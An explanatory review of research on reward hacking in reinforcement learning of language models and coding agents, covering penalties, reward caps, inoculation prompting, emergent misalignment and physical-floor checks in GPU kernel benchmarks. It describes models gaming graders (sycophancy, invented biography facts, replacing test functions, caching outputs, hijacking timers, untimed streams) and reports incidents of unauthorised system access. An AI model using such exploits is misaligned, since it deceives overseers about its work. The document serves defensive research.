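When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed. The models stopped trying to solve the problems and gave answers that avoided the penalty, such as code that returned its input unchanged. With a light penalty, models learned the exploit and kept using it despite occasionally being penalised.

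### Screening out flagged answers

Developers can also drop flagged answers from training, so that the model learns nothing from them. Even with perfect labels, this failed in four of ten runs.

The labels were perfect only under a definition that requires an exploit to both replace the test function and give a wrong solution. An answer that replaced the function but also solved the problem therefore stayed in the training data and earned the full reward. Training made replacement more common, including on problems that the model couldn't solve. Moya and colleagues' analysis of shared parameters allows for this kind of spread, in which reinforcing one group of answers raises the probability of a related group. A penalty discourages the exploit, whereas screening only withholds the reward for it.

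In the earlier round, three screened runs with perfect labels ended with an average exploit rate of 0.9%, but three successes in a row would happen about 22% of the time even if four in ten such runs fail. The earlier runs were also half as long. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop version of the project, reported that the best interventions matched training without the loophole and caused no significant increase in exploits. The ten-run study, however, concluded that no intervention fully prevented exploits without some loss of performance, and that better monitoring doesn't replace careful environment design.

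Some methods need no detector for particular exploits. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an agent that screens each new experience and rejects those that would steer its learning towards an exploit. In four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, its true performance stayed close to that of an agent with access to the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions of the prompt's words close to the original model's, but does not penalise changes in its answers. On three tasks, exploit rates stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Both methods act on the learner and leave the faulty reward in place, so neither offers the guarantee that comes from removing the reward for an exploit.

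### A medical adviser that agrees with the patient

Closing the loophole is harder to define in Wong and colleagues' medical environment than in one where a program can replace its own tests. The model answers patients' questions from an online forum, and each question ends with a suggestion from the patient, such as that smoking might strengthen the gums. Half of these suggestions are wrong. An answer earns 1 point if it agrees with a physician's reference answer, and 0.5 points if it is wrong but agrees with the patient.

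This imitates a grader that mostly values correctness but also favours agreement with people. The model learned the exploit, sycophancy, even though a correct answer always earns more. Always agreeing with the patient earns 1 point on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75. The model initially answered only about 25% of the training questions correctly, so agreeing was a far easier way to score.

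A version without the loophole exists, because each question comes with a physician's answer. The designer has to remove both the half point and the suggestions from the training questions, although real patients will still make suggestions. If only the half point were removed, agreeing with every suggestion would still earn 0.5 on average, because half of the suggestions are right, and would still score higher than a model that is right a quarter of the time.

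The closed version still relies on a proxy. A language model decides whether an answer agrees with the physician's, and in a check of 50 cases, human reviewers agreed with its decisions 96% of the time. The physician's answer may also be incomplete. More importantly, Wong and colleagues could remove the bias towards agreement because they had added it. A grader trained on people's ratings learns that bias from the ratings, so there may be no separate line of code to delete.

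After some adjustment, detection worked better here than on the coding task. The original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. Wong and colleagues then lowered the probe's threshold, used easier questions and dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. These changes cut the sycophancy rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with undefended training, down to the level of models trained without the loophole. They also reduced performance by 1.2 points. An improved judge cut the sycophancy rate by 23.2 points with no measurable loss in performance.

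The adjusted probe was a crude filter that flagged about 75% of sycophantic answers in the test data, but also 48% of the non-sycophantic ones. Dropping so many good answers did little damage, probably because enough remained for training. Wong and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled examples from the environment, so a developer would need some reliable labels to copy the method.

### Capping a reward learned from human preferences

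A cap can help with graders like this one, which have no bug to fix but become unreliable at high scores. Unlike the speed of a GPU program, helpfulness has no physical limit, so the designer has to choose the cap.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, do this by comparison. They take the reward model's score $r$ for a new answer and its score $r_{\text{ref}}$ for an answer to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning. The training reward is a sigmoid of the difference:

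$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Under the standard statistical model of preferences, the reward is the probability that a rater would prefer the new answer, so Fu and colleagues call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR.

PAR is both reward shaping and a bound, because it transforms an existing reward into one that lies between 0 and 1. It isn't potential-based, so it may change which policy is best, and this is intended.

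Unlike the hard caps discussed earlier, the sigmoid creates no ties. It always rises, so an exploit that outscored an honest answer before the transformation still does afterwards, but by less. Suppose an honest answer scores 5 above the reference and an exploit scores 10 above it. The sigmoid reduces the difference in reward from 5 points to about 0.0066. In Fu and colleagues' main experiments, the KL penalty subtracts 0.005 for each unit by which an answer's log-probability rises above the original model's. An increase of 1,000 units would be needed to cancel the untransformed gain, but only about 1.3 to cancel the transformed one. Bounding the reward therefore lets a weak KL penalty restrain the exploit, much as a cap on program scores can make a fixed penalty reliable.

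### What the capped reward achieved

Fu and colleagues first tested simple limits on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model they trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They capped the reward model's scores during training. Lower caps reduced those scores but raised the win rate, or how often a separate judging model preferred the trained model's answers to its answers before reinforcement learning. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had the same effect. Both results support the idea that very high scores had stopped reflecting quality.

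They then compared PAR with other methods after one pass through the training data.

| Method | Limit on the training reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reward | None | 0.1 |
| Clipping | Within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6 |
| Averaged reward models | None | 60.7 |
| Min–max rescaling | 0 to 1, from the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
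| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8 |

*Win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, from Fu and colleagues. A rate of 50% means no change from the starting model.*

The failure of clipping is weak evidence against fixed caps because clipping's limits follow the running mean. The ceiling rises with the model's scores, so the model can keep gaining by pushing them higher. Averaging several reward models worked fairly well without any cap, so a better grader is an alternative to a cap.

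Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, which makes the model change erratically. Fu and colleagues prove that if every per-step reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much about the results. The training curves are better evidence, since the critic's error was visibly more stable with PAR.

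On another dataset of human preferences, unmodified PPO failed for three of four models. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps without PAR but stayed stable with it. Llama3.1-8B's win rate also collapsed without PAR and stayed above 60% with it. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without PAR, so a cap isn't always needed.

Fu and colleagues found that the cap had only a limited effect on the win rate at each run's best checkpoint, so a developer who stopped unmodified training at the right moment would get much of the benefit. That moment is hard to identify. With PAR, the model stays good for longer, and the reward levels off, which gives a usable signal of when to stop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preference data without a separate reward score, was also simple and effective on these datasets.

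PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic, as expected from Fu and colleagues' explanation. GRPO may also weaken PAR because it divides reward differences by their spread within each group of answers. If every answer in a group earns between 0.993 and 1, this division scales the tiny differences back up and undoes part of the bound.

Language models did most of the judging in these experiments. As a check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers and preferred the PAR-trained model's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, close to the judging model's 68.5%. They did not check unmodified training in the same way.

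### An exploit that fits under the cap

A capped score failed in a newer experiment. In Wong and colleagues' third environment, Qwen3-4B writes one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward includes scores for detail (the number of factual claims divided by 15, capped at 1), the share of claims that a Wikipedia excerpt supports, and writing quality. The supposed loophole is that detail counts double.

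| Score | Before training | Equal weights | Double weight on detail | Double weight, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

*Average scores in the biography environment, from Wong and colleagues.*

When detail had double weight, the model learned to pack about 14 claims into a paragraph, and the excerpt supported about one in nine of them. The model invented dates, places and awards. The cap removed any gain from writing 30 claims, but 15 false ones still earned full marks.

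The equal-weight version doesn't really close the loophole either. Its reward is the sum of the three scores, minus a small deduction for overly simple text. The model trained on it gets at most $0.37 + 0.49 + 0.54 = 1.40$. The model that invents facts gets 1.46 under the same formula, so the invented biographies would still have ranked higher with equal weights, but the training runs didn't produce them. A better design might reward only supported claims, as long as the check for support is reliable.

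Neither the original judge nor the original probe prevented the invention. After changes like those in the medical environment, the best judge reduced the exploit rate by 86.2 percentage points and the best probe by only 9. The improved judge did well partly because it was a more capable model with a lower threshold for flagging.

### What learned exploits do outside the task

So far, the damage has been limited to the task with the loophole. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* gives reasons to worry about wider harm. Training that produces reward hacking may also produce models that comply with training for motives of their own, and a model that games its rewards might do poor work if developers delegate safety research to it.

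In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns to exploit its training rewards also misbehaves elsewhere, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. By their account, a model trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments also behaved badly on unrelated tasks once it had discovered exploits. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because nobody trained the model on the unrelated bad behaviour. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the effect outside Anthropic's production training and, as their title indicates, found some of it there too.

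MacDiarmid and colleagues compared ways of preventing this. Penalties based on accurate labels worked because they stopped the model from learning the exploits. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that exploits are acceptable, also greatly reduced the wider misalignment, although the model still learned to exploit the training tasks. The idea is that cheating against its instructions would teach the model that it is the kind of system that cheats, but with permission it learns only to do as it is told.

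In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different pattern in Hacker Opus, a version of Claude they deliberately trained on the worst environments they could find. It exploited graders in many ways, but did no worse than the regular model on safety tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet.

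The exception was requests that looked like graded tasks. When the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was visible in the environment, Qi and colleagues could get the model to do things it otherwise refused. What the model learned on graded tasks seems to have spread to other graded tasks, but not to ordinary conversation. Possibly it treated exploiting a grader as an expected part of such tasks, which would leave its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

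The two studies used different models and training, so they don't show which result is typical, but both are reasons to fix environments before training. If exploits lead to broad misalignment, fixing the environment removes the cause. If the harm stays within graded tasks, it is still serious for coding agents, which spend much of their time working with visible tests and scores. In either case, giving a model permission to exploit is a less complete answer. It can limit how far the harm spreads, but the model still practises the exploits during training. If Qi and colleagues' result is typical, there is also less spread to prevent.

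### Giving permission during training

The advantage of permitting reward hacking is that a developer can do so without knowing where the loopholes are. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sets out five wordings for the prompt. The most permissive explains that the developers are testing their environments and asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". A milder one says that the only goal is to pass the grading script. A neutral version only describes the exploits. The other two forbid them, and the harsher one adds that "Only dangerously misaligned AIs" would use them.

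That last wording is risky if the environment still rewards exploits. Training will then reinforce them regardless of the prompt, and the model will learn to do something its instructions describe as a sign of misalignment. By the reasoning behind inoculation prompting, forbidding an exploit while still rewarding it could be worse than not mentioning it.

Permitting an exploit during training doesn't reliably stop a model from using it later, when the prompt no longer allows it. In the earlier round of the Qwen3-4B coding experiments, inoculation prompts gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. Some models rarely used the exploit once the prompt was removed, while others had learned it almost completely. The wording that protected best also hurt honest performance most. These results don't contradict those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, who measured misalignment on other tasks,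 whereas these experiments measured whether the exploit persisted.

*Countdown-Code* compares similar defences on Qwen2.5-7B after training on examples that included exploits. Prompts, penalties and cleaner examples all brought the exploit rate below 20%. Prompts worked faster than penalties, but only penalties and cleaner examples preserved honest performance. Removing every exploit from the examples before reinforcement learning kept the exploit rate near zero throughout, and true reward reached about 0.78. Like closing a loophole, this is done once, before reinforcement learning starts, but someone must first identify the exploits in the data.

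How developers give permission seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to instil a general acceptance of reward hacking instead of permitting it in a prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-aligned system. It then trained on ImpossibleBench's short coding problems, with hints about how to cheat, while a control model trained on the same problems with the loopholes patched. The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Apparently, a model can absorb the claim that exploits are fine without this changing what it learns from using them.

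Asking for exploits may also make a model better at them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. After training on some kinds of exploit, Qwen models became better at finding others, but only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. Inoculation prompting aims for roughly this result, where the skill appears only on request. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models improved whether or not the prompt asked for hacks. For models like these, giving permission to hack during training would not limit the skill to cases where the developer wants it.

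The same experiments suggest that results from Wong and colleagues' coding task may not generalise. Without a request to look for exploits, Qwen models learned them very slowly, whereas the model in every undefended run in the run_tests() environment learned its exploit quickly. One difference is that the run_tests() exploit needs only a few lines of code and works on every problem. How easily a model finds a loophole by chance probably matters as much as whether one exists.

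Evidence from commercial training is thinner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause, but reported that biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models. It suspects, with some evidence, that updated training environments are responsible. But successive models differ in many other ways, so the trend alone doesn't show how much the environments contributed. Anthropic also concedes that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking is becoming harder to reduce during training.

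## Physical limits as score bounds in GPU programming

Unlike the helpfulness of an answer, the speed of a program has a physical limit, which a designer can calculate from the hardware.

A *kernel* is a routine that a graphics processor (GPU) runs to carry out a step of a neural network, such as multiplying matrices. A language model receives a slow reference program, usually written with the PyTorch library, and has to write a faster kernel that gives the same output. A grader compares the outputs on test inputs, times both programs and scores the speed-up, the reference's time divided by the kernel's time. This score grows without limit as the kernel's reported time approaches zero, whether the model found a better method or interfered with the clock.

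### The shortest possible running time

KernelBench is a widely used collection of GPU programming tasks. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, explains how to calculate a *physical floor*, or shortest possible running time. Its example is multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices of 16-bit (BF16) numbers on an Nvidia H100.

The product of two $N \times N$ matrices, with $N = 4096$, has $N^2$ entries. Each entry takes about $N$ multiplications and $N$ additions, for a total of about $2N^3$, or $1.37 \times 10^{11}$, operations. The H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. The GPU must also read two matrices from memory and write one back, at two bytes per entry. Moving these roughly 100 million bytes takes about 0.03 ms at the H100's peak bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

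A GPU can calculate while it moves data, so the two times can overlap. But the program can't finish before either job is done, which gives

$$T_{\text{floor}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bandwidth}}\right).$$

The floor for this multiplication is 0.138 ms. Adding the two matrices instead would move just as much data but require only 17 million additions, so memory bandwidth would set the floor at 0.03 ms.

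A reported time of 0.01 ms for the multiplication is therefore impossible. A program that did no work and reported 0.15 ms would pass, because an extremely fast program that did the multiplication might take that long. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends looking more closely at times near the limit. The calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware and no delay in starting the program, and most well-optimised kernels take longer.

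The delay in starting a kernel matters most on small tasks. Dozens of the original KernelBench tasks ran for only microseconds, so this delay could be much of their measured time. The updated tasks are meant to run for 1 to 15 ms. The running time of one task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. The change was meant to make real differences in speed visible, but larger tasks should also make the floor on running time a better check, since the floor doesn't include the starting delay.

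### Rescaling, rejecting and capping

A designer who knows the floor can build it into the score. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, do this for 235 tasks that they extracted from 124 AI models. Their software traces each reference program, counts its operations and the data it has to move, and calculates a floor $T_{\text{SOL}}$ for Nvidia's B200 GPU. (SOL stands for "speed of light".) If a baseline program takes $T_b$ and the submitted kernel takes $T_k$, the score is

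$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}}.$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the floor scores 1, and a very slow one scores close to 0. A kernel with wrong output scores 0 at any speed.

Lin and colleagues designed the score mainly to show how much room for improvement remains, since a kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the floor. The score also limits how much one fake result can raise the average. Faking the result on one task, instead of matching the baseline, raises the average score over all 235 tasks by at most 0.002. In a plain average of speed-ups, one fake 1,000-fold speed-up would add more than 4.

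The formula alone allows scores above 1. If the floor is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a reported time of 10 microseconds scores 5. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that no time falls below the floor, and any that does triggers an audit of both the kernel and the bound. Capping the score at 1 would be worse, because impossible results would then receive full marks.

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same choice for a benchmark of 30 operations from Alibaba's production systems. They score by dividing the floor by the measured time, and treat any value above 1 as an evaluation error. They also hide the floors from the agents to keep them from fitting their results to those values, though an agent that can read the reference program and identify the GPU can still estimate the floor itself.

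A training cap works differently. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained Qwen3-8B to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. A kernel earns 0.4 points if it compiles and another 1 if its output is correct. A correct kernel with a speed-up of $s \ge 1$ also earns

$$\min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right).$$

A twofold speed-up earns 0.375 points, and a fourfold speed-up earns the maximum of 1.5. This cap prevents a faked 1,000-fold speed-up from earning more than a fourfold one, but a model can still get the full 1.5 points by faking a fourfold speed-up.

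To compare the three uses, suppose that the baseline for the H100 matrix multiplication takes 0.20 ms.

| Reported time (ms) | Speed-up | SOL score | Check against the floor | AMDKernelVault speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 | Pass | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1.33 | 0.84 | Pass | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 4 | Audit | Reject | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 20 | Audit | Reject | 1.5 |
| 0.0002 | 1,000 | Audit | Reject | 1.5 |

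*Treatment of the same reported times under three kinds of limit. A faked time gets the same treatment as a real one.*

Liu and colleagues chose a single cap for every task. On this task, a time of 0.05 ms would earn full marks, though no H100 could achieve it. On other tasks, the cap is too low to reward real progress. In two of their examples, the trained model wrote correct kernels that were 5.18 and 9.13 times faster than the reference, and both earned the same reward. A physical cap would vary by task, because the largest possible speed-up is the baseline's time divided by the floor.

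Liu and colleagues say the cap is meant to limit the effect of noisy measurements, and they do not present it as a defence against cheating. They say training is not very sensitive to the exact cap, since typical speed-ups during training stayed well below it. Because of that gap, a faked speed-up can still score higher than honest work. On one benchmark, the trained model's average speed-up of 1.46 is worth about 0.11 points, for a total of 1.51, while a faked fourfold speed-up would bring the total to 2.9.

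Even so, the cap greatly reduces how much one faked result can change the model. Suppose seven of eight sampled kernels earn 1.4 points and the eighth has a faked 1,000-fold speed-up. The fake would score about 33 points above the group's average without the cap, but only 1.3 above it with the cap. The cap has this effect only because Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's usual division by the spread of the group's rewards. With that division, the fake's advantage would be about 2.6 with or without the cap.

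Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a moving cap that clips any reward more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the last 100 rewards. This cap is also a response to abnormal timings. It has the same weakness as the clipping that failed in preference training, since fake results would raise the mean, and therefore the cap, if they became common.

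### How agents fake a fast kernel

Lin and colleagues ran an optimising agent on all of their tasks and rejected 589 of its submissions, or 14.5%. They sort the exploits into three families. In a concurrency exploit, the program moves its work to where the timer doesn't measure it, such as a background thread or a separate queue of GPU work (a stream). In state caching, it stores the right answer during the correctness check and returns it during the timed runs. The third family, environment manipulation, includes replacing the timing functions and calculating at lower precision than the task specifies.

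| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4 |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3 |
| Work on an untimed stream | 100 | 2.5 |
| Stored outputs | 67 | 1.6 |

*The most common exploits in SOL-ExecBench, from Lin and colleagues.*

Most of the countermeasures are environment-level constraints. Each timed run gets fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, which makes stored answers harder to reuse. The evaluation software runs every submission in a separate process, clears the GPU's cache between runs, forbids extra streams, counts threads and checks that the timing functions have not been replaced. A language model also reads the code for exploits that these checks might miss, and people review any program before it becomes a new baseline.

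Some of these restrictions affect legitimate programs. Kernels can't use several streams even when there is a good reason to, and the memory settings can disadvantage programs outside PyTorch on tasks that need more than half of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues accept the ban on multiple streams because they expect it to make little difference to large language model kernels.

A floor would catch some of these exploits much more easily than others. Copying a stored result for the H100 matrix multiplication takes about 0.02 ms, far below the floor of 0.138 ms, so the floor would expose it. Calculating at lower precision, which accounts for 44% of the rejected submissions, is harder to catch because it often gives a speed-up that a legitimate program could also reach. A program that controls the timer can report any time, including a plausible one. *CANN Bench* (2026), which scores kernels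 for Huawei's Ascend processors against hardware and algorithmic limits, states that the score is meaningful only if the outputs and running times come from the submitted kernel.

Other exploits run in plausible times, so limits on speed don't affect them. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists programs that call the existing PyTorch routine and then pass the result through a custom kernel that only copies it, adds zero or multiplies by one. These programs run at about the speed of the reference. Under AMDKernelVault's formula, such a program would earn 1.4 of the 2.9 available points unless another check stopped it.

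Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They asked agents to write kernels in FlyDSL, a little-known programming language, but also accepted correct programs that relied on PyTorch or on ready-made kernels. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the tests, yet FlyDSL code accounted for only 43.8% of its programs' GPU time. The evaluation records this share but doesn't reject programs for it.

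Limits on what counts as a valid program do address such shortcuts. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), an automatic check of each candidate's code before compilation rejects candidates that contain no GPU kernel of their own or leave all of the work to existing libraries. A rejected candidate can never become the best attempt, however fast it is. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), which compares the safeguards in several kernel-writing systems, lists a similar rule for the trained model Kevin-32B, which earns no reward if it uses PyTorch or writes no CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs.

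The same Autoresearch system closes a loophole that KernelBench also reports. A program can request memory without filling it, and may receive memory that still holds the reference program's correct output. It then passes the correctness check without calculating anything. The system keeps the reference output in place until the check is over, so the GPU can't reassign that memory to the program being tested.

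### What each layer caught

The largest record of physical floors in use comes from public competitions. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues added KernelGuard, a set of checks, to three competitions to write kernels for AMD GPUs (*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*). The evaluation code was public, and both people and coding agents took part. KernelGuard combines fixed rules written by experts, conservative physical floors and a language model that checks for cheating. It turns the model's high-confidence findings into additional fixed rules, which take less compute to run and are easier to inspect.

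Before KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were identified as hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were. The rate fell by about 89%, but there was no control group. Competitors may have changed methods or stopped submitting as the competitions progressed. One agent can also submit the same exploit hundreds of times, so a few participants could account for much of the change. Neither figure includes exploits that no reviewer or check recognised.

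Baslak and colleagues give no separate result for the floors. *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026), from Turing, a company that builds training data and benchmarks, gives some indication of what floors contribute. In KernelQuest, a kernel must do real work in the Triton language, give correct output on hidden inputs, keep the required precision, and beat both a baseline and a target that an engineer has already reached. On 97 of the 100 tasks, it must also stay above a physical floor.

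Four agents made 1,200 runs, and the checks rejected 565 of them before speed could count. Of the rejected runs, 170 had measured speeds at or above the target, so a grader that measured only speed would have counted them as successes. Not all 565 were exploits, since some programs failed to load.

One task was to speed up an attention calculation, with a target speed-up of 1.63. Eleven of the twelve runs produced a program that beat the target, but only the slowest of these, at 1.70, was valid. Of the other ten, seven used faster hardware units that calculate at lower precision, and an eighth imitated full precision on half-precision hardware. Another replaced the attention calculation with an approximate formula and reported a speed-up of 27.86, which put its runtime below the physical floor. Turing describes only this one of the ten as impossibly fast, and the correctness check would have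 rejected it even without the physical limit, because it gave wrong answers on one of the hidden input distributions.

| Source | Defences | Reported result | Separate result for floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Runtime checks, judging model, audits below the floor | 14.5% of submissions rejected | None |
| Baslak and colleagues | Fixed rules, floors, judging model | Hacked share down from 3.45% to 0.37% | None |
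| Turing | Hidden inputs, precision and structure rules, floors | 565 of 1,200 runs rejected | One example, which another check also caught |
| Yang and colleagues | Hidden floors, correctness tests | Correct programs often relied on existing kernels | None |

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tasks, agents and definitions of a violation all differ. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision inside a program if the inputs and outputs have matching formats and the result meets a tight tolerance. Turing forbids it on its full-precision tasks even when the output is accurate enough. A kernel that passes Lin and colleagues' benchmark could therefore count as a violation in Turing's.

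Some evidence also supports stricter tests that don't use physical limits. Turing reports that the best model's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 when Meta's KernelBench-Verified added hidden input distributions and a stronger baseline to KernelBench. The stronger baseline would have lowered the figure even for legitimate kernels, so the drop doesn't measure cheating alone. But a check against a physical limit would have been unlikely to flag an average speed-up of 1.43.

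The Stanford lab warns that new exploits appear after each round of patches and are often harder to detect, so it recommends inspecting every high-scoring kernel. KernelGuard speeds up this cycle by turning its model's findings into rules, and *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates both the attack and the repair.

### Rules in the prompt

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) at the company Intellifusion relied more heavily on instructions. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, they used teams of Claude agents to write three kernels for a public contest. People set the rules and redirected the search when it stalled, but did not review or edit the kernel code.

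In early runs, the agents sometimes reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 times on a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. The evaluation software reused the same memory addresses for its inputs, and the agents had written kernels that recognised an address and returned the stored output from the first run.

Luo and colleagues responded by adding rules to every agent's initial prompt. The rules forbid storing outputs by input identity, reusing buffers between runs and taking shortcuts that work only on particular test samples. If a kernel depends on a cache that would also be useful in deployment, the agent must report the kernel's speed with and without stored data.

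The agents could also edit only the kernel, not the evaluation code, data or reference program. That restriction doesn't prevent this exploit, because a kernel can store outputs without touching any other file. SOL-ExecBench targets the loophole directly by giving each run new input addresses.

Luo and colleagues don't report exploit rates before or after the rules, so their results don't show how often the agents obeyed. For one of the three kernels, the mixture-of-experts kernel, the contest's organisers independently measured a speed 1.71 times that of the contest's baseline. Luo and colleagues' own figures imply a ratio of about 1.97, so the independent test confirmed most of the speedup.

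### When an honest program looks too fast

Another of the three kernels had a speed-up of 1,101, and this one appears to be legitimate. Its task is to score the earlier tokens in a text and return the positions of the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. If the text has no more than 2,048 tokens, the answer includes all of them, so the program doesn't need to calculate any scores. The PyTorch reference calculates them anyway. In 69 of the contest's 128 test cases, every text was short enough for this shortcut.

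A rule that rejected every speed-up above 1,000 would have rejected this kernel as well as the fake. A physical lower limit on runtime works better here, even a naive one that assumes the program must calculate every score. One typical test case has 15 texts with up to 1,984 tokens each. Scoring them all takes at most about 490 million operations, or 0.0005 ms even at the H100's BF16 rate, and reading the data takes about as long on a B200. The kernel takes about 0.004 ms, mostly to start the program, which is well above the naive limit.

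On a larger task, the same kind of shortcut can take less time than the floor. Some original KernelBench tasks asked for a result that is always the same, such as the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean of a row with 4,096 entries is always 1/4,096. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix in BF16, a naive floor on an H100 includes about 0.01 ms to read the input. A correct program can skip the read and write the constant.

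Whether that is an exploit depends on the intended objective. The program avoids the task if the designer wants a fast softmax, but a good engineer would also remove this expression if it appeared in a production system. METR excluded 43 tasks from its own KernelBench evaluation for this and other faults. KernelBench's maintainers repaired faulty tasks where they could, but kept some unusual operations that also occur in real models. A result below the floor can therefore come from a faulty task as well as a cheating program, and rejecting it automatically would hide the difference.

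Lin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their bounds. Their software uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so it can't account for savings from compression, constants or repeated data. The top-2,048 kernel gains its speed from one of these input values, the length of each text.

The operation count can also be wrong, because $2N^3$ applies to the standard method of multiplying matrices. Strassen's 1969 algorithm splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. One round would lower the arithmetic part of the H100 floor from 0.138 to about 0.121 ms, although the extra additions and data movement can cancel the gain in practice. The 0.138 ms floor therefore applies only to the standard algorithm, not to the task itself.

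The memory part of the floor assumes that the inputs come from the GPU's main memory. If the evaluation software runs a kernel repeatedly on the same small inputs, the inputs may stay in the much faster cache, and a legitimate kernel can then run faster than the floor allows. Lin and colleagues clear the cache before each run, which makes the assumption hold.

### When a fake stays above the floor

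The opposite error, missing a fake, is probably more common. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the best agent, GPT-5.5, averaged 10.7% of the speed that the floors allow, with operations weighted by their importance in production. If an honest kernel runs at that level, a fake one can appear nine times faster without its reported time falling below the floor.

The gap between honest kernels and the physical limit is much wider for some operations than for others. On operations limited by memory, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a median of 20.7% of the maximum speed, so a faked result could show a speed-up of about 5 over the honest kernel without exceeding the limit. On operations limited by arithmetic, the median was 0.9%, so a faked result could show a speed-up of about 110. Physical limits are therefore the weakest check on the operations where current agents have the most room to improve.

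Training could teach a model to report fake times just above the physical floor. If a grader rejects every time below the floor but gives more reward for faster kernels, these fake times receive the most reward. A model could discover this by trial and error without knowing how to calculate the floor. A low cap on the speed reward weakens the incentive to report times close to the floor.

A designer can raise the floor with a better model of the hardware. The simple calculation assumes that the GPU reads each input from main memory only once. If the chip's fast internal memory is too small to keep all the data for reuse, any program has to fetch some of it again. Lin and colleagues' software can account for the size of this memory, which gives a higher floor that is still valid for the given algorithm.

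Using the speed of the best existing program as the limit would catch even more fake results, but it would also reject real improvements. In a later experiment, Yang and colleagues gave an agent performance measurements and a library of optimisation advice. The agent's kernels were faster than the hand-tuned ones in production on both attention operations they tested.

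## Deliberate attacks on hardened environments

Most of the exploit rates so far come from agents that nobody had told to cheat. A low rate among them may mean that the environment has few openings, or that the agents didn't look for any. The 0.8% exploit rate that remained in Thaman's hardened environment fits either explanation. To tell which is right, researchers need to test the environment with agents that deliberately search for openings.

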